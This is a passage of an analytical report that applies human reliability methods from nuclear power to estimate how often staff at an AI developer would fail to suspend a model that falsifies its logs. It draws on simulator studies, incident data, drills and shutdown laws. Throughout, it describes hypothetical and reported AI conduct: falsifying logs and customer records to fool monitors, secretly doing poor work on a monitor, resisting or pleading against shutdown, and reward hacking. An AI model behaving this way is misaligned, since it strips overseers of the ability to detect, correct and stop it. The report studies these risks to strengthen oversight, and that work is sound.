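Radpour cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, so combining human and AI judgment can help. It is less clear whether this benefit would extend to monitoring a model that falsifies its logs, because such a model, unlike static electricity in a laboratory, conceals the danger. An AI monitor that reads the same false log as the safety team could be misled in the same way, and one based on the same underlying model as the agent might share some of its blind spots.

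### When the system influences its overseers

An AI system could affect both the evidence about its behaviour and the people who judge that evidence. This is a possible shared cause of failure that ordinary HRA does not include. *The Law of Stop* argues that a sufficiently capable AI system could act strategically to avoid being interrupted, and in experiments, models have resisted shutdown or concealed their behaviour. A faulty reactor can mislead its operators, as the indicator light did at Three Mile Island, but it cannot change its behaviour in response to their suspicion.

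In the worked case, if the model altered the customers' server records to match its own log, the two sources would look independent but would agree because the same model had changed both. A model could also mislead the safety team when answering its questions, or secretly do poor work if staff asked it to help build a monitor.

A system might influence people without deceiving them about the facts. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) asked people to spend about ten minutes planning a week's schedule and playing a question-and-answer game with a small robot, which behaved either sociably or like a machine. Participants could then choose to switch the robot off, and for some of them it objected. The final sample was 85 people, nearly all students, divided among the four combinations of manner and objection.

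People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine before it objected. The researchers had expected the sociable robot to have the greater effect, and they suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's earlier impression of the machine-like one. In an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made intelligent, agreeable suggestions during a game.

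These results can't supply a multiplier for an HEP, because the participants had little at stake and a robot in the same room is different from an agent on a distant server. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which every participant obeyed instructions to give a robot what appeared to be the strongest possible electric shock, despite feeling uncomfortable. So a firm order may overcome reluctance, but in the worked case the lead is the person who has to give the order, and the model might make the same plea to every possible decision maker.

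Concealment could also link human failure to the failure of automated monitoring. The event tree for the worked case combines a 20 percent chance that monitoring misses the falsification with a 40 percent chance that people then fail to suspend the model. That 40 percent mostly reflects honest confusion about a logging bug and slow investigation. If monitoring missed the false entries because the model was good at hiding them, the safety team might be more likely to miss them too.

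At high dependence, the human failure probability would rise from 0.4 to (1 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.7. The frequency of permanent damage would rise from 0.008 to 0.014 per year, or from once in 125 years to about once in 70. This adjustment would not apply if monitoring had failed for an unrelated reason, such as a power cut. The analyst therefore needs to know how often the monitor might miss the falsification and why.

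## Test the estimate against incidents, simulators and drills

The estimate of 0.42 for the worked case comes from invented inputs and from methods designed for reactor crews. A real developer would have better inputs, but the result would still need checking against what people do. The record of AI incidents is the obvious place to start.

### How often people have stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's *The Law of Stop* includes a study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by a non-profit. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents without seeing each other's answers, then settled some disagreements by personal judgement and the rest by rules fixed in advance. The study excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

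In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In most of the other 241, an institution intervened, for example when a company withdrew a product or a regulator suspended a permit. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

Perez also asked whether anybody could have stopped the system. A stop counted as available if a person or body could have activated it, either with a switch or by using a legal power. Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available. Usually the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use.

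Over all 1,213 incidents the counts are slightly different, because three incidents with a stop also fell into one of these two groups. An available stop went unused in 342 incidents and a stop was absent in 633, which leaves 238 in which somebody used an available stop. The crude rate at which available stops went unused is therefore

$$\frac{342}{342 + 238} = \frac{342}{580} \approx 0.59$$

It is tempting to compare this 59 percent with the 42 percent in the worked case, but it isn't a human error probability. The main reason is that the database collects things that went wrong. If staff suspend a misbehaving model before it does any harm, the public may never hear about it. Suppose that a failure to stop a system is *k* times as likely to enter the database as a successful stop. Then

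$$\frac{\text{HEP}}{1-\text{HEP}} = \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{342}{238} \approx \frac{1.44}{k}$$

The true failure rate is about 13 percent if *k* is 10 and about 1.4 percent if *k* is 100. Nobody knows what *k* is, so the database is compatible with almost any HEP an analyst might propose.

The meaning of "available" causes a different problem. An HEP assumes a cue and a deadline, but some of the 342 unused stops may have been legal powers held by a regulator that did not know about the problem. A company that could have switched off its own system, but had no legal duty to, might fall into either group. The two language models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents.

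An HRA analyst would say such a company had a stop available, whatever the law required. Reclassifying all 507 incidents that lacked only legal authority would raise the rate to 849 out of 1,087, or 78 percent. That rate is too high, because many of the 507 involved deepfakes and similar material that had already spread across other companies' platforms.

The classification also depends little on whether a stop came in time. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 as a stop, although one of the cars had already killed a pedestrian. Perez counts no stop in the case of a shopping mall that withdrew its security robots days after one hit a child. Both would probably be failures under the definition in the worked case, because the harm had already happened.

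The incidents closest to the worked case are the 120 that involved agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. People or automatic cut-offs stopped the system in 32 percent of these incidents, compared with 18 percent of those involving non-agentic systems. The published counts imply that an available stop went unused in about 47 of the 120, a crude rate of roughly 55 percent of the incidents where a stop was available. But two thirds of the 120 incidents involved physical harm, often from cars or robots, and the two language models often disagreed about how autonomous a system was. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, whose operators could not correct it at the first attempt.

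### How well HRA predicted the performance of reactor crews

Nuclear researchers avoid the problem of missing successes by putting every crew through the same simulated emergency. For the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through emergencies in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how the crews would perform.

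In one emergency, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. All fourteen crews succeeded in the easy version. In the harder version, the instruments that normally show radiation on the steam side had failed, and seven crews did not complete the task.

Another emergency involved a loss of feedwater, after which the crews had to start feed and bleed. In the harder version, two of the three water-level readings that should have prompted them were wrong. A crew that noticed the true level had enough time to act, but some crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater that they never questioned the readings. Staff at the hypothetical AI developer could make the same mistake if they concentrated on repairing a logging bug.

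Every team received the same detailed descriptions, yet *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread in their predictions at nearly three orders of magnitude. Some of the HEPs for the hardest tasks were too low. Some analysts had not examined diagnosis at all. Others had correctly listed the crews' difficulties but hardly changed their numbers to reflect them. No method was consistently cautious, so an analyst can't assume that any one of them gives a safe upper limit.

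The teams made the opposite mistake about dependence. Most of the analysts used THERP's dependence formulas and overestimated the chance of a second failure after a first. Every crew that failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out still started it before the core was damaged. The NRC study suggests that analysts gave too much weight to fixed facts, such as the same crew and procedure, and too little to new information as an accident develops. This is a reason to doubt the estimate that the deputy in the worked case would fail 29 to 48 percent of the time after the lead had failed. But the reactor crews got new cues as conditions worsened, and the deputy might not get any.

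### The same methods in different hands

Only one method in the Halden experiments was used by more than one team of analysts, so it was hard to separate the effects of the method from those of the analyst. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by giving each of four methods to at least two teams. The nine teams could also visit the American plant whose crews they were studying and interview its trainers. Four crews took part, although a simulator fault kept one out of the easiest scenario.

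| Task | Crews that failed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coolant pumps and start a backup pump to protect their seals | 4 of 4 | Alarms from an unrelated electrical fault |
| Isolate a damaged steam generator after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 | The leak was hidden at first, and other procedures took priority |
| Start feed and bleed | 0 of 4 | A flow reading was misleading, but crews had trained for this |
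| Isolate a damaged steam generator with no complications | 0 of 3 | None |

In the first task, the crews had seven to nine minutes to start the backup pump safely before the seals became too hot. They took four to six minutes to notice that the cooling had failed. Members of two crews suggested starting the pump, but no crew did it in time.

The second task shows how much a result can depend on the deadline. Three of the four crews kept the valve on the damaged generator from opening, which was the purpose of the task. Two of those three took longer than the 40 minutes allowed, so they counted as failures. If the researchers had scored only whether the valve opened, the failure rate would have been one in four instead of three in four. An AI developer whose 72-hour deadline was a guess could get an equally misleading failure rate from its drills.

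Encouragingly, most teams gave higher HEPs to the harder tasks. But teams using any method other than ASEP appeared to underestimate the HEP for the first task, which all four crews failed. ASEP is a fairly simple method with a diagnosis curve like THERP's. One of the two SPAR-H teams gave similar HEPs to all the tasks, while the other distinguished between them but set the HEP for the hardest one too low. SPAR-H's developers had acknowledged that they had not benchmarked the method against industry data.

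For most tasks, the highest HEP was between 10 and about 30 times the lowest. The ratio was roughly 1,000 for the easiest task, even though every team agreed it was the easiest. Forester and colleagues traced the differences to several ordinary decisions. Some analysts, but not all, gave crews credit for correcting their mistakes. Small differences in the estimated time to carry out an action changed the time left for diagnosis, which produced large differences in the HEP when analysts applied the ASEP curve. One team misunderstood the definition of a task and gave it a very low HEP.

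Two teams using the same method also sometimes produced nearly the same HEP for different reasons, with one expecting a poor diagnosis and the other expecting mistakes in carrying out the response. In the worked case, one analyst might reach 0.42 mainly because they expect the safety team to be slow, and another because they expect the incident lead to be reluctant. The first report would lead the developer to hire investigators, and the second to change the lead's instructions. A developer that pays for a second, independent analysis should compare the reasons as well as the totals.

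The simulator results make an HEP of 0.42 seem more plausible, since trained crews failed at least half the time in three scenarios with hidden or competing cues. The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the results don't show how often such conditions arise. But they suggest that when a cue is hidden, analysts should worry more about estimates that are too low than about ones that are too high.

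### What a few trials can show

With only three or four crews per task, the observed failure rates are very uncertain. Forester and colleagues handled this with Bayesian updating, in which an analyst starts with a range of plausible values for a probability and revises that range as results come in.

A convenient way to describe the starting range is a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it works as though the analyst had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. After *f* failures in *n* trials, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *f*, *b* + *n* − *f*), so the new mean is

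$$\frac{a + f}{a + b + n}$$

Forester and colleagues started from Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard prior for letting the data determine the answer. Four failures in four trials then give a mean failure probability of 4.5/5, or 0.90, with a 95 percent chance that the true value is above 0.64.

Successes are much less informative. Three successes in three trials give a mean failure probability of 0.125, with a 90 percent range from 0.0006 to 0.44. Four successes in four trials give a mean of 0.10, so the easiest task in the table has a higher mean than a harder one only because one crew did not attempt it.

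In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018) points out that if fourteen out of fourteen crews succeed, researchers can't tell whether the true human error probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Fourteen straight successes would happen 87 percent of the time in the first case and nearly always in the second. Bye, who worked on the Halden experiments, warns people who collect data from training sessions about this limit.

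### Updating the worked case with drills

An AI developer could run its own trials by staging a suspected case of falsified logs. The trials could test the estimate that a lead who knows about the danger waits too long 17 percent of the time. A suitable starting distribution is Beta(0.5, 2.5), which has a mean of 0.5/3, or about 0.17, and a 90 percent range from about 0.001 to 0.57. It has the weight of only three trials, which seems right for an estimate borrowed from reactor crews.

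The developer then runs twelve drills, and the lead waits too long in one (these results are invented too). The distribution becomes Beta(1.5, 13.5), with a mean of 1.5/15, or 0.10. The 90 percent range is still wide, from about 0.01 to 0.25. If the analyst had been more confident in the original estimate and started with Beta(5, 25), the same drills would have lowered the mean only to 0.14.

The overall estimate changes even less. With 0.10 in place of 0.17, the probability that no order goes out in time is

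$$1 - (0.70 \times 0.90) = 0.37$$

This is only slightly below 0.42, because slow or mistaken recognition causes most of the failures and these drills did not test it.

Very low HEPs are out of reach. If the true HEP were 0.01, the chance of getting through *n* independent drills without a failure would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 percent confidence that the HEP is below 0.01, the developer needs enough successful drills to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

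$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

Showing that the HEP is below 0.01 takes 299 drills without a failure, or almost 25 years of monthly drills. Showing that it is below 0.1 takes only 29. A developer could realistically test a safety case's claim that people fail in no more than one incident in ten, but not a claim of one in a hundred.

When there are only a few drills, the analyst learns more from recording times than from recording only passes and failures. If the safety team takes 49 hours to recognise the problem and the pass mark is 50 hours, the drill counts as a success, although it was nearly a failure. Recording the hours lets the analyst estimate the median and spread of recognition times directly.

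Suppose twelve drills confirm the median of 24 hours, and the analyst keeps the wider of the two spreads used earlier (σ = 0.978). The uncertainty in the median, as a 90 percent range, is then a factor of

$$e^{1.645 \times 0.978/\sqrt{12}} \approx 1.6$$

in either direction, or about 15 to 38 hours. The chance of taking more than 50 hours could be anywhere from 11 to 39 percent. The earlier estimate of 23 percent lies near the middle, so even a year of monthly drills would not settle the matter.

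### Why drills understate reluctance

These calculations assume that people behave in a drill as they would in a real incident. That is plausible when engineers are revoking credentials, but much less so when a lead has to suspend a commercial product, because in a drill nobody loses 10 million dollars and no executive will ask the lead to justify the refunds.

The threshold formula shows how much this could matter. The lead's private threshold was 20 percent because missing a real danger seemed four times as bad as ordering a needless suspension. In a drill, a needless suspension might be only a twentieth as painful, while assessors would still treat a failure to halt as serious. The threshold would then be

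$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 4} \approx 1.2\%$$

When the safety team reports a 5 percent chance of falsification, the same lead would suspend the model in a drill but wait in real life, and even a hundred successful drills would not reveal the problem. This concern has some support from aviation, where airline pilots rehearse go-arounds but seldom carry them out when the rules require it.

Giving each drill less weight would make the estimate more cautious but wouldn't solve the problem. If each of the twelve drills counted as a quarter of a real incident, the distribution would become Beta(0.75, 5.25), with a mean of 0.125 instead of 0.10. Giving evidence less weight is reasonable when it is merely noisy, but drills without lost revenue are probably biased in one direction.

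A better drill would have real consequences. The developer could suspend the model for a small group of customers, so that the lead would have to deal with their complaints. It could also start some drills without warning by sending the support desk a realistic customer report. An announced drill wouldn't test detection, because everyone would already be looking for a problem.

In some drills, the staged discrepancy should come from a harmless bug. If the cause is always falsification, staff will learn that suspending the model in a drill is always safe. Harmless cases do not make scoring harder, because a 5 percent chance of falsification justifies suspension whatever the actual cause.

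Different people should also take the lead's role, because twelve drills with one lead provide very little evidence about the deputy. Bye's review of the Halden experiments found large differences between crews and concluded that teamwork mattered more as situations became more complex. It also found that the adviser who was supposed to provide an independent view tended mainly to double-check the procedure. Drills could show whether a deputy does the same.

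### Pooling drills and simulating people

One developer will never run enough drills to measure a small HEP, but several could combine their results. The NRC's SACADA database holds results from operators' simulator training. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, looked for ways to turn those records into probabilities with Bayesian methods. AI developers could record their drills in a common format for the same purpose, although their teams and procedures probably differ more than those of nuclear plants.

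Another approach replaces the people with language models. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to play the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, with one agent in charge and others inclined to defer to it. The simulated Three Mile Island crew took 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, close to the 138 minutes the researchers give for the real crew.

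That agreement is weaker than it looks because the simulation covered only about 150 minutes, the prompts described how each operator tended to behave, and a hidden moderator corrected agents that recovered implausibly early. Even with these prompts and corrections, the simulations passed only 43.5 percent of the researchers' realism checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6 percent for Chernobyl. A developer might use such a simulation to find ideas for drills, but shouldn't count its results as trials in a Bayesian update.

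### Whether reliability engineering transfers to AI

Some engineers think AI developers should borrow much more from older industries. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of smart people had ever made. He wanted developers to write hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each application and how much error was acceptable.

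A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer takes a more limited view in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The engineer thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI that is smarter than people, because there are no decades of failure data or detailed causal models, but that some of its concepts remain useful, such as the distinction between evident and hidden failures.

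A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure, while a flat spare can go unnoticed until the driver needs it. Similarly, a faulty procedure for suspending a model may go unnoticed until an emergency. This is a strong argument for drills, even when there are too few to measure an HEP. The engineer also warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can teach it to deceive more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

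*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to Achiam from an AI safety researcher who was once a physicist at an engineering firm. Colleagues there built equipment that had to work the first time, including part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the equipment had to do and in what conditions. They also understood it well enough to predict the measurements from each test, so a mismatch showed them that they had missed something.

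The physicist argues that nobody has this understanding of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. Nobody could write a detailed specification for such a system, because its value would lie in doing things no one had thought of. The physicist still considers the engineering practices the minimum needed for a system that has to work the first time, and thinks AI companies are nowhere near being able to apply them.

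Engineers who commented on the article disagreed about how much this matters. One suggested making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks first, as car makers do without solving every traffic problem. The physicist replied that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter recommended Leveson's methods, including STPA, because they require engineers to specify the outcomes to avoid rather than everything the system should do. A third, with experience of large computer systems, said that beyond about 99.9 percent, each improvement in reliability costs far more than the one before.

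The objection applies more to some parts of the worked case than to others. Engineers can specify that every running copy must lose its credentials without understanding the model's reasoning, and they can test this repeatedly. They can also observe how long people take to decide. Recognition is more vulnerable, because a drill can include only the kinds of falsification its designers have imagined. If a new model hid its actions in a way no drill had covered, staff recognition times from those drills could be as misleading as the car's record on the dry track.

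## Lower the probability of a late or missed stop

In about 42 percent of incidents in the worked case, nobody orders a full suspension in time. Staff recognise the problem too late 30 percent of the time, and a lead who knows about it waits too long 17 percent of the time. A safety measure justifies a lower estimate only if the analyst can say which input it changes and why.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that a person overseeing an AI system needs: the power to affect what it does, enough knowledge to see when and how to act, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The list helps identify measures that address the wrong weakness. In the worked case, a second off switch would do little because the incident lead already has the power to suspend the model but lacks timely knowledge and perhaps willingness.

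### Write the halt criteria in advance

In the SPAR-H calculation, adequate procedures lowered the failure probability from 0.80 to 0.17. This reduction came from a multiplier, not from observing people follow a better procedure, so rules that people have used are worth examining.

*The Law of Stop* describes a rule from the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. If a train stalled, its guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The rule specified what to do when information was missing, which is when people are most tempted to assume that all is well.

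A similar rule for the worked case might be: "If the customer's records still disagree with the activity log, the incident lead must suspend the model by hour 60, unless the safety team has reproduced the missing entries with the suspected bug." According to the IDHEAS values, a lead who knows the deadline waits too long in about 4 percent of cases instead of 17 percent. The exception could also prevent some misdiagnoses, because an unrelated bug would not reproduce the missing entries.

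The rule would cause many needless halts. If 5 percent of unexplained discrepancies were falsification, the developer would halt the model needlessly 19 times for each justified halt. At 10 million dollars each, the needless halts would cost 190 million dollars, to avoid a loss of 1 billion. That is a good bargain for the public, but an executive who has paid for a dozen needless halts may well want an exception for the next discrepancy.

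People do make exceptions to stopping criteria, as airline pilots do when they continue unstable approaches and NASA did before the Challenger launch. An analyst should therefore check how often a developer has waived its criteria before assuming that they make a late or missed stop less likely.

### Let people close to the evidence stop the system

California's refinery rule, which took effect in October 2017, lets any employee recommend a shutdown but leaves the order to the qualified operator in charge of the unit. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations also covers contractors' employees and requires employers to document both the recommendations and the shutdowns.

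An analyst could use those records to find out how often somebody recommended a shutdown and the operator refused, whereas public records of AI incidents mostly omit the stops that worked.

Evidence that the rule prevents accidents is thin. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) reports that refineries have complied and that safety has improved significantly, but the board was assessing its own regulation. The rule also requires root-cause analysis, studies of human factors and other measures, and the board did not separate their effects from that of the authority to stop work.

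In the worked case, the developer could let the safety team order a suspension directly. If this saved 12 of the 16 hours planned for decision and coordination, staff would have 62 hours for recognition instead of 50, and the chance of being too slow would fall from 23 to about 17 percent. If the team could only recommend a suspension, the developer would need a time limit for the lead's answer. California's rule gives employers 30 days to answer a written hazard report but sets no limit for answering a recommendation to shut down.

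Under the same rule, an employer may reject a recommendation from a formal safety review only in writing, and only because the recommendation contains material factual errors, is irrelevant to process safety or is infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible. An AI developer could apply the same test to anyone who wants to waive a halt.

Letting more people order a halt makes misuse easier. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Impostors can also fool AI agents. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match an agent's owner's, and the agent obeyed instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A developer that widens this authority has to check who is giving the order.

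### Rehearse the stop

Results from reactor simulators offer some support for rehearsal. In the American study, all four crews succeeded at feed and bleed, which they had trained for, but failed at a less familiar task. The tasks also differed in other ways, so training may explain only part of the contrast.

If staff in the worked case practised with falsified logs as well as outages, recognition times might vary less, and the lead would learn how late an order can safely go out. Reducing the error factor for recognition times from 5 to 3 would lower the chance of slow recognition from 23 to 14 percent, and a lead who knew the deadline would wait too long 4 percent of the time. Drills take staff away from other work, and staff who expect them may mistake a real incident for an exercise. Somebody should be able to confirm immediately whether a drill is under way.

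A cheaper measure is to remind people that a stop exists. Boston's transit authority tried this in 2026. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, and his clothing caught in the machinery. He died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two had pulled at him briefly, but nobody had pressed the marked stop button. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that transit staff reached him after more than 22 minutes.

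The authority then ran a campaign telling riders to press the button in an emergency. On July 31, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. Axios (2026) reported that a bystander pressed the button and the escalator stopped within about two minutes. The woman went to hospital with a hand injury.

Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked. If the chance of somebody pressing the button in time had been 50 percent throughout, a failure followed by a success would still have happened one time in four. Because the campaign was a response to an accident that went very badly, the next one would probably have gone better anyway. News of the death may also have taught riders as much as the campaign did.

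The circumstances also differed. In July, the person who pressed the button was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). In February, riders were passing on a parallel staircase.

Riders had also used these buttons before. Somebody pressed one at Back Bay station in 2011, when an escalator accident injured a man, according to NBC10 Boston. CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* describes a passenger pressing one at the same station in September 2021, after an escalator ran backwards and hurt nine people. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes passers-by stopping another escalator in June 2026. Counting only the two at Davis makes the change look much larger than it may have been.

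### Make halts easier to reverse and delay permanent damage

The lead's private threshold for halting was 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the developer could restore service within an hour, a needless suspension might seem only a tenth as bad as before. The threshold would then be

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+4} \approx 2.4\%$$

The safety team's 5 percent estimate would then be enough. In the IDHEAS tree, an analyst could argue that the lead was no longer reluctant, which would lower the chance of waiting too long from 17 percent to 0.3 percent. The 0.3 percent figure is probably too low for a lead who has never suspended a working product.

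Uncertain evidence has led AI developers to halt some of their work. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal uses that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Anthropic rolled back some of Mythos Preview's training in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored. In April, the company froze some of its training environments.

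These examples are encouraging, but the models were still in development, so the companies did not have to withdraw a service from paying customers. Anthropic did not disclose its two halts until August, which shows how easily outsiders can miss a successful stop.

A broad halt can do serious economic damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the department then issued a second order with the same effect. According to one analysis that Perez cites, the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs, although the effects of the halt are hard to separate from those of the spill.

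But a halt that is too narrow still counts as a failure in the worked case. Limiting how long a suspension lasts is safer than limiting how much it covers, for example by suspending every copy for 12 hours and then reviewing the evidence.

The developer could also extend the deadline. Perez recommends delaying irreversible actions and keeping essential records where an agent can't reach them. If an unexplained discrepancy automatically extended retention of the last clean backups by 72 hours, staff would have 122 hours to recognize the problem, and the chance that they would be too slow would fall from 23 percent to about 5 percent. The main cost would be storage. This looks like the best value of any measure here, provided that the model can't alter the backups and does no other lasting harm in the meantime.

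### Stop without waiting for a decision

The failures at Salem 1 in 1983 led regulators to rely less on operators. Each circuit breaker there had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal used only one, which failed in both breakers, while the operators' manual trip used both. The NRC required plants with similar breakers to connect the automatic signal to both devices.

Its 1984 rule on failures to scram went further. It required pressurized-water reactors to have equipment, separate and different from the normal trip system, that would start auxiliary feedwater and shut down the turbine if the reactor failed to trip. Some designs also needed a second scram system. The difference in equipment matters because a fault that disables one device may also disable an identical backup. Failures to scram were too rare for a good before-and-after comparison, so the case for the change rests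 mainly on engineering.

An automatic stop also works only for conditions its designers expected. The Harvard Crimson's *Woman Falls Down Subway Escalator* describes a 2007 accident at Harvard Square in which an escalator jammed on a woman's clothing and shut itself off. But the escalator at Davis station kept running with a man caught in it.

Some researchers propose AI processors that stop working unless somebody periodically renews their authorisation. The developer in the worked case could make the model's credentials expire in a similar way. A timer would start when a customer reported missing log entries. The credentials would expire at hour 60 unless two people renewed them, so a delayed decision would halt the model.

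The system could still fail if staff wrongly blamed a bug and renewed the credentials, which follows from the 10 percent chance of a persistent wrong reading. Suppose that staff also renew them in 5 percent of the remaining cases, and that the timer itself fails 1 percent of the time. The failure probability is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.99) \approx 0.15$$

If commercial pressure led staff to renew the credentials in half of the remaining cases, the probability of a late or missed stop would be 0.55, which is higher than with no timer. An analyst should therefore check how often staff have let credentials expire when renewal would have been more convenient.

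### Compare the measures

The table shows the effect of changing one measure at a time. The inputs are invented or come from methods for reactor crews, so the ranking of the results is more useful than their exact values.

| Measure in the worked case (invented) | Input that changes | No halt in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% |
| Safety team may order a suspension | Slow recognition: 23% to 17% | 38% |
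| Written deadline for the order | Waiting too long: 17% to 4% | 33% |
| Suspension that is quick to reverse | Waiting too long: 17% to 0.3% | 31% |
| Backups kept for another 72 hours | Slow recognition: 23% to 5% | 29% |
| Rehearsals with falsified logs | Slow recognition: 23% to 14%; waiting too long: 17% to 4% | 25% |
| Credentials that expire by default | Delay leads to a halt | 15% |

The reductions can't all be multiplied together, because rehearsals and a written deadline both help the lead learn when to act, and multiplying both would count that improvement twice. But keeping the backups and setting a deadline change different inputs, and together they would lower the failure probability to about 18 percent.

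As calculated, none of the measures in the table removes the 10 percent chance of a persistent wrong reading. Fixing the developer's known logging bugs would reduce that chance to 2.5 percent, and adding expiring credentials would then bring the total chance of failure down to about 8 percent. The total would satisfy a safety case that allowed one failure in ten only after both changes.

### Account for harm caused by stopping

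A careless stop can itself cause an accident. An escalator's emergency stop can throw riders off balance, so operators use a gradual stop when there is no emergency. A chemical plant may release toxic gas if its operators shut it down in the wrong order.

In July 2013, a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters later put out a fire in the locomotive and left it switched off, as the railway instructed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

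An AI agent that manages servers could leave them in a dangerous state if engineers suspended it halfway through an update. The halt procedure should cover how to handle unfinished changes and scheduled tasks, and how to preserve the logs. The analyst should count this risk among the downsides of a needless halt, which raises the threshold for ordering a halt.

Frequent false alarms also do less visible harm, because staff may learn to explain away real warnings. In 2014, a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had warned of high pressure, but staff attributed it to a common, long-standing problem with condensate. Staff at an AI developer could form the same habit if logging bugs turned out to cause most halts. If this doubled the chance of a persistent wrong reading to 20 percent, the failure probability with expiring credentials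 would rise from 15 to about 25 percent.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Few laws require anyone to stop a dangerous AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop. Three of the seven apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, one of Korea's two framework laws, and Vietnam's AI law.

| Provision | Trigger | Authority to halt | Deadline |
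|---|---|---|---|
| EU stop function (Article 14) | None stated | An assigned overseer must be able to interrupt the system | None |
| EU duty to suspend (Article 26) | The deployer has reason to think that proper use may be dangerous | The deployer, over its own use | No number of hours |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency may request it | None |
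| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables required labels | The provider must revoke the licence | 96 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | None; the developer must report it | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The most precise deadline for a stop concerns labels on AI-generated content. SB 53 is closer to the worked case because it requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk. But the law allows 15 days to report, so a developer could comply and still report long after the 72 hours had passed.

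The two EU duties in the table cover only high-risk systems, and a model that manages ordinary customers' servers might not qualify. The duties also appear to be on hold, since an amendment postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separately, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power doesn't give the company's incident lead a rule to follow.

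In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act, and a request for reconsideration would not delay the order. However, Perez notes that the power would apply after an incident has occurred, not when harm is imminent. That could be too late in the worked case.

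Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other proposals, none of which is law. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A decision made before release would not help the incident lead, so the regulator would also need to be able to act quickly against a model already in use.

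### Proposals to pace AI development

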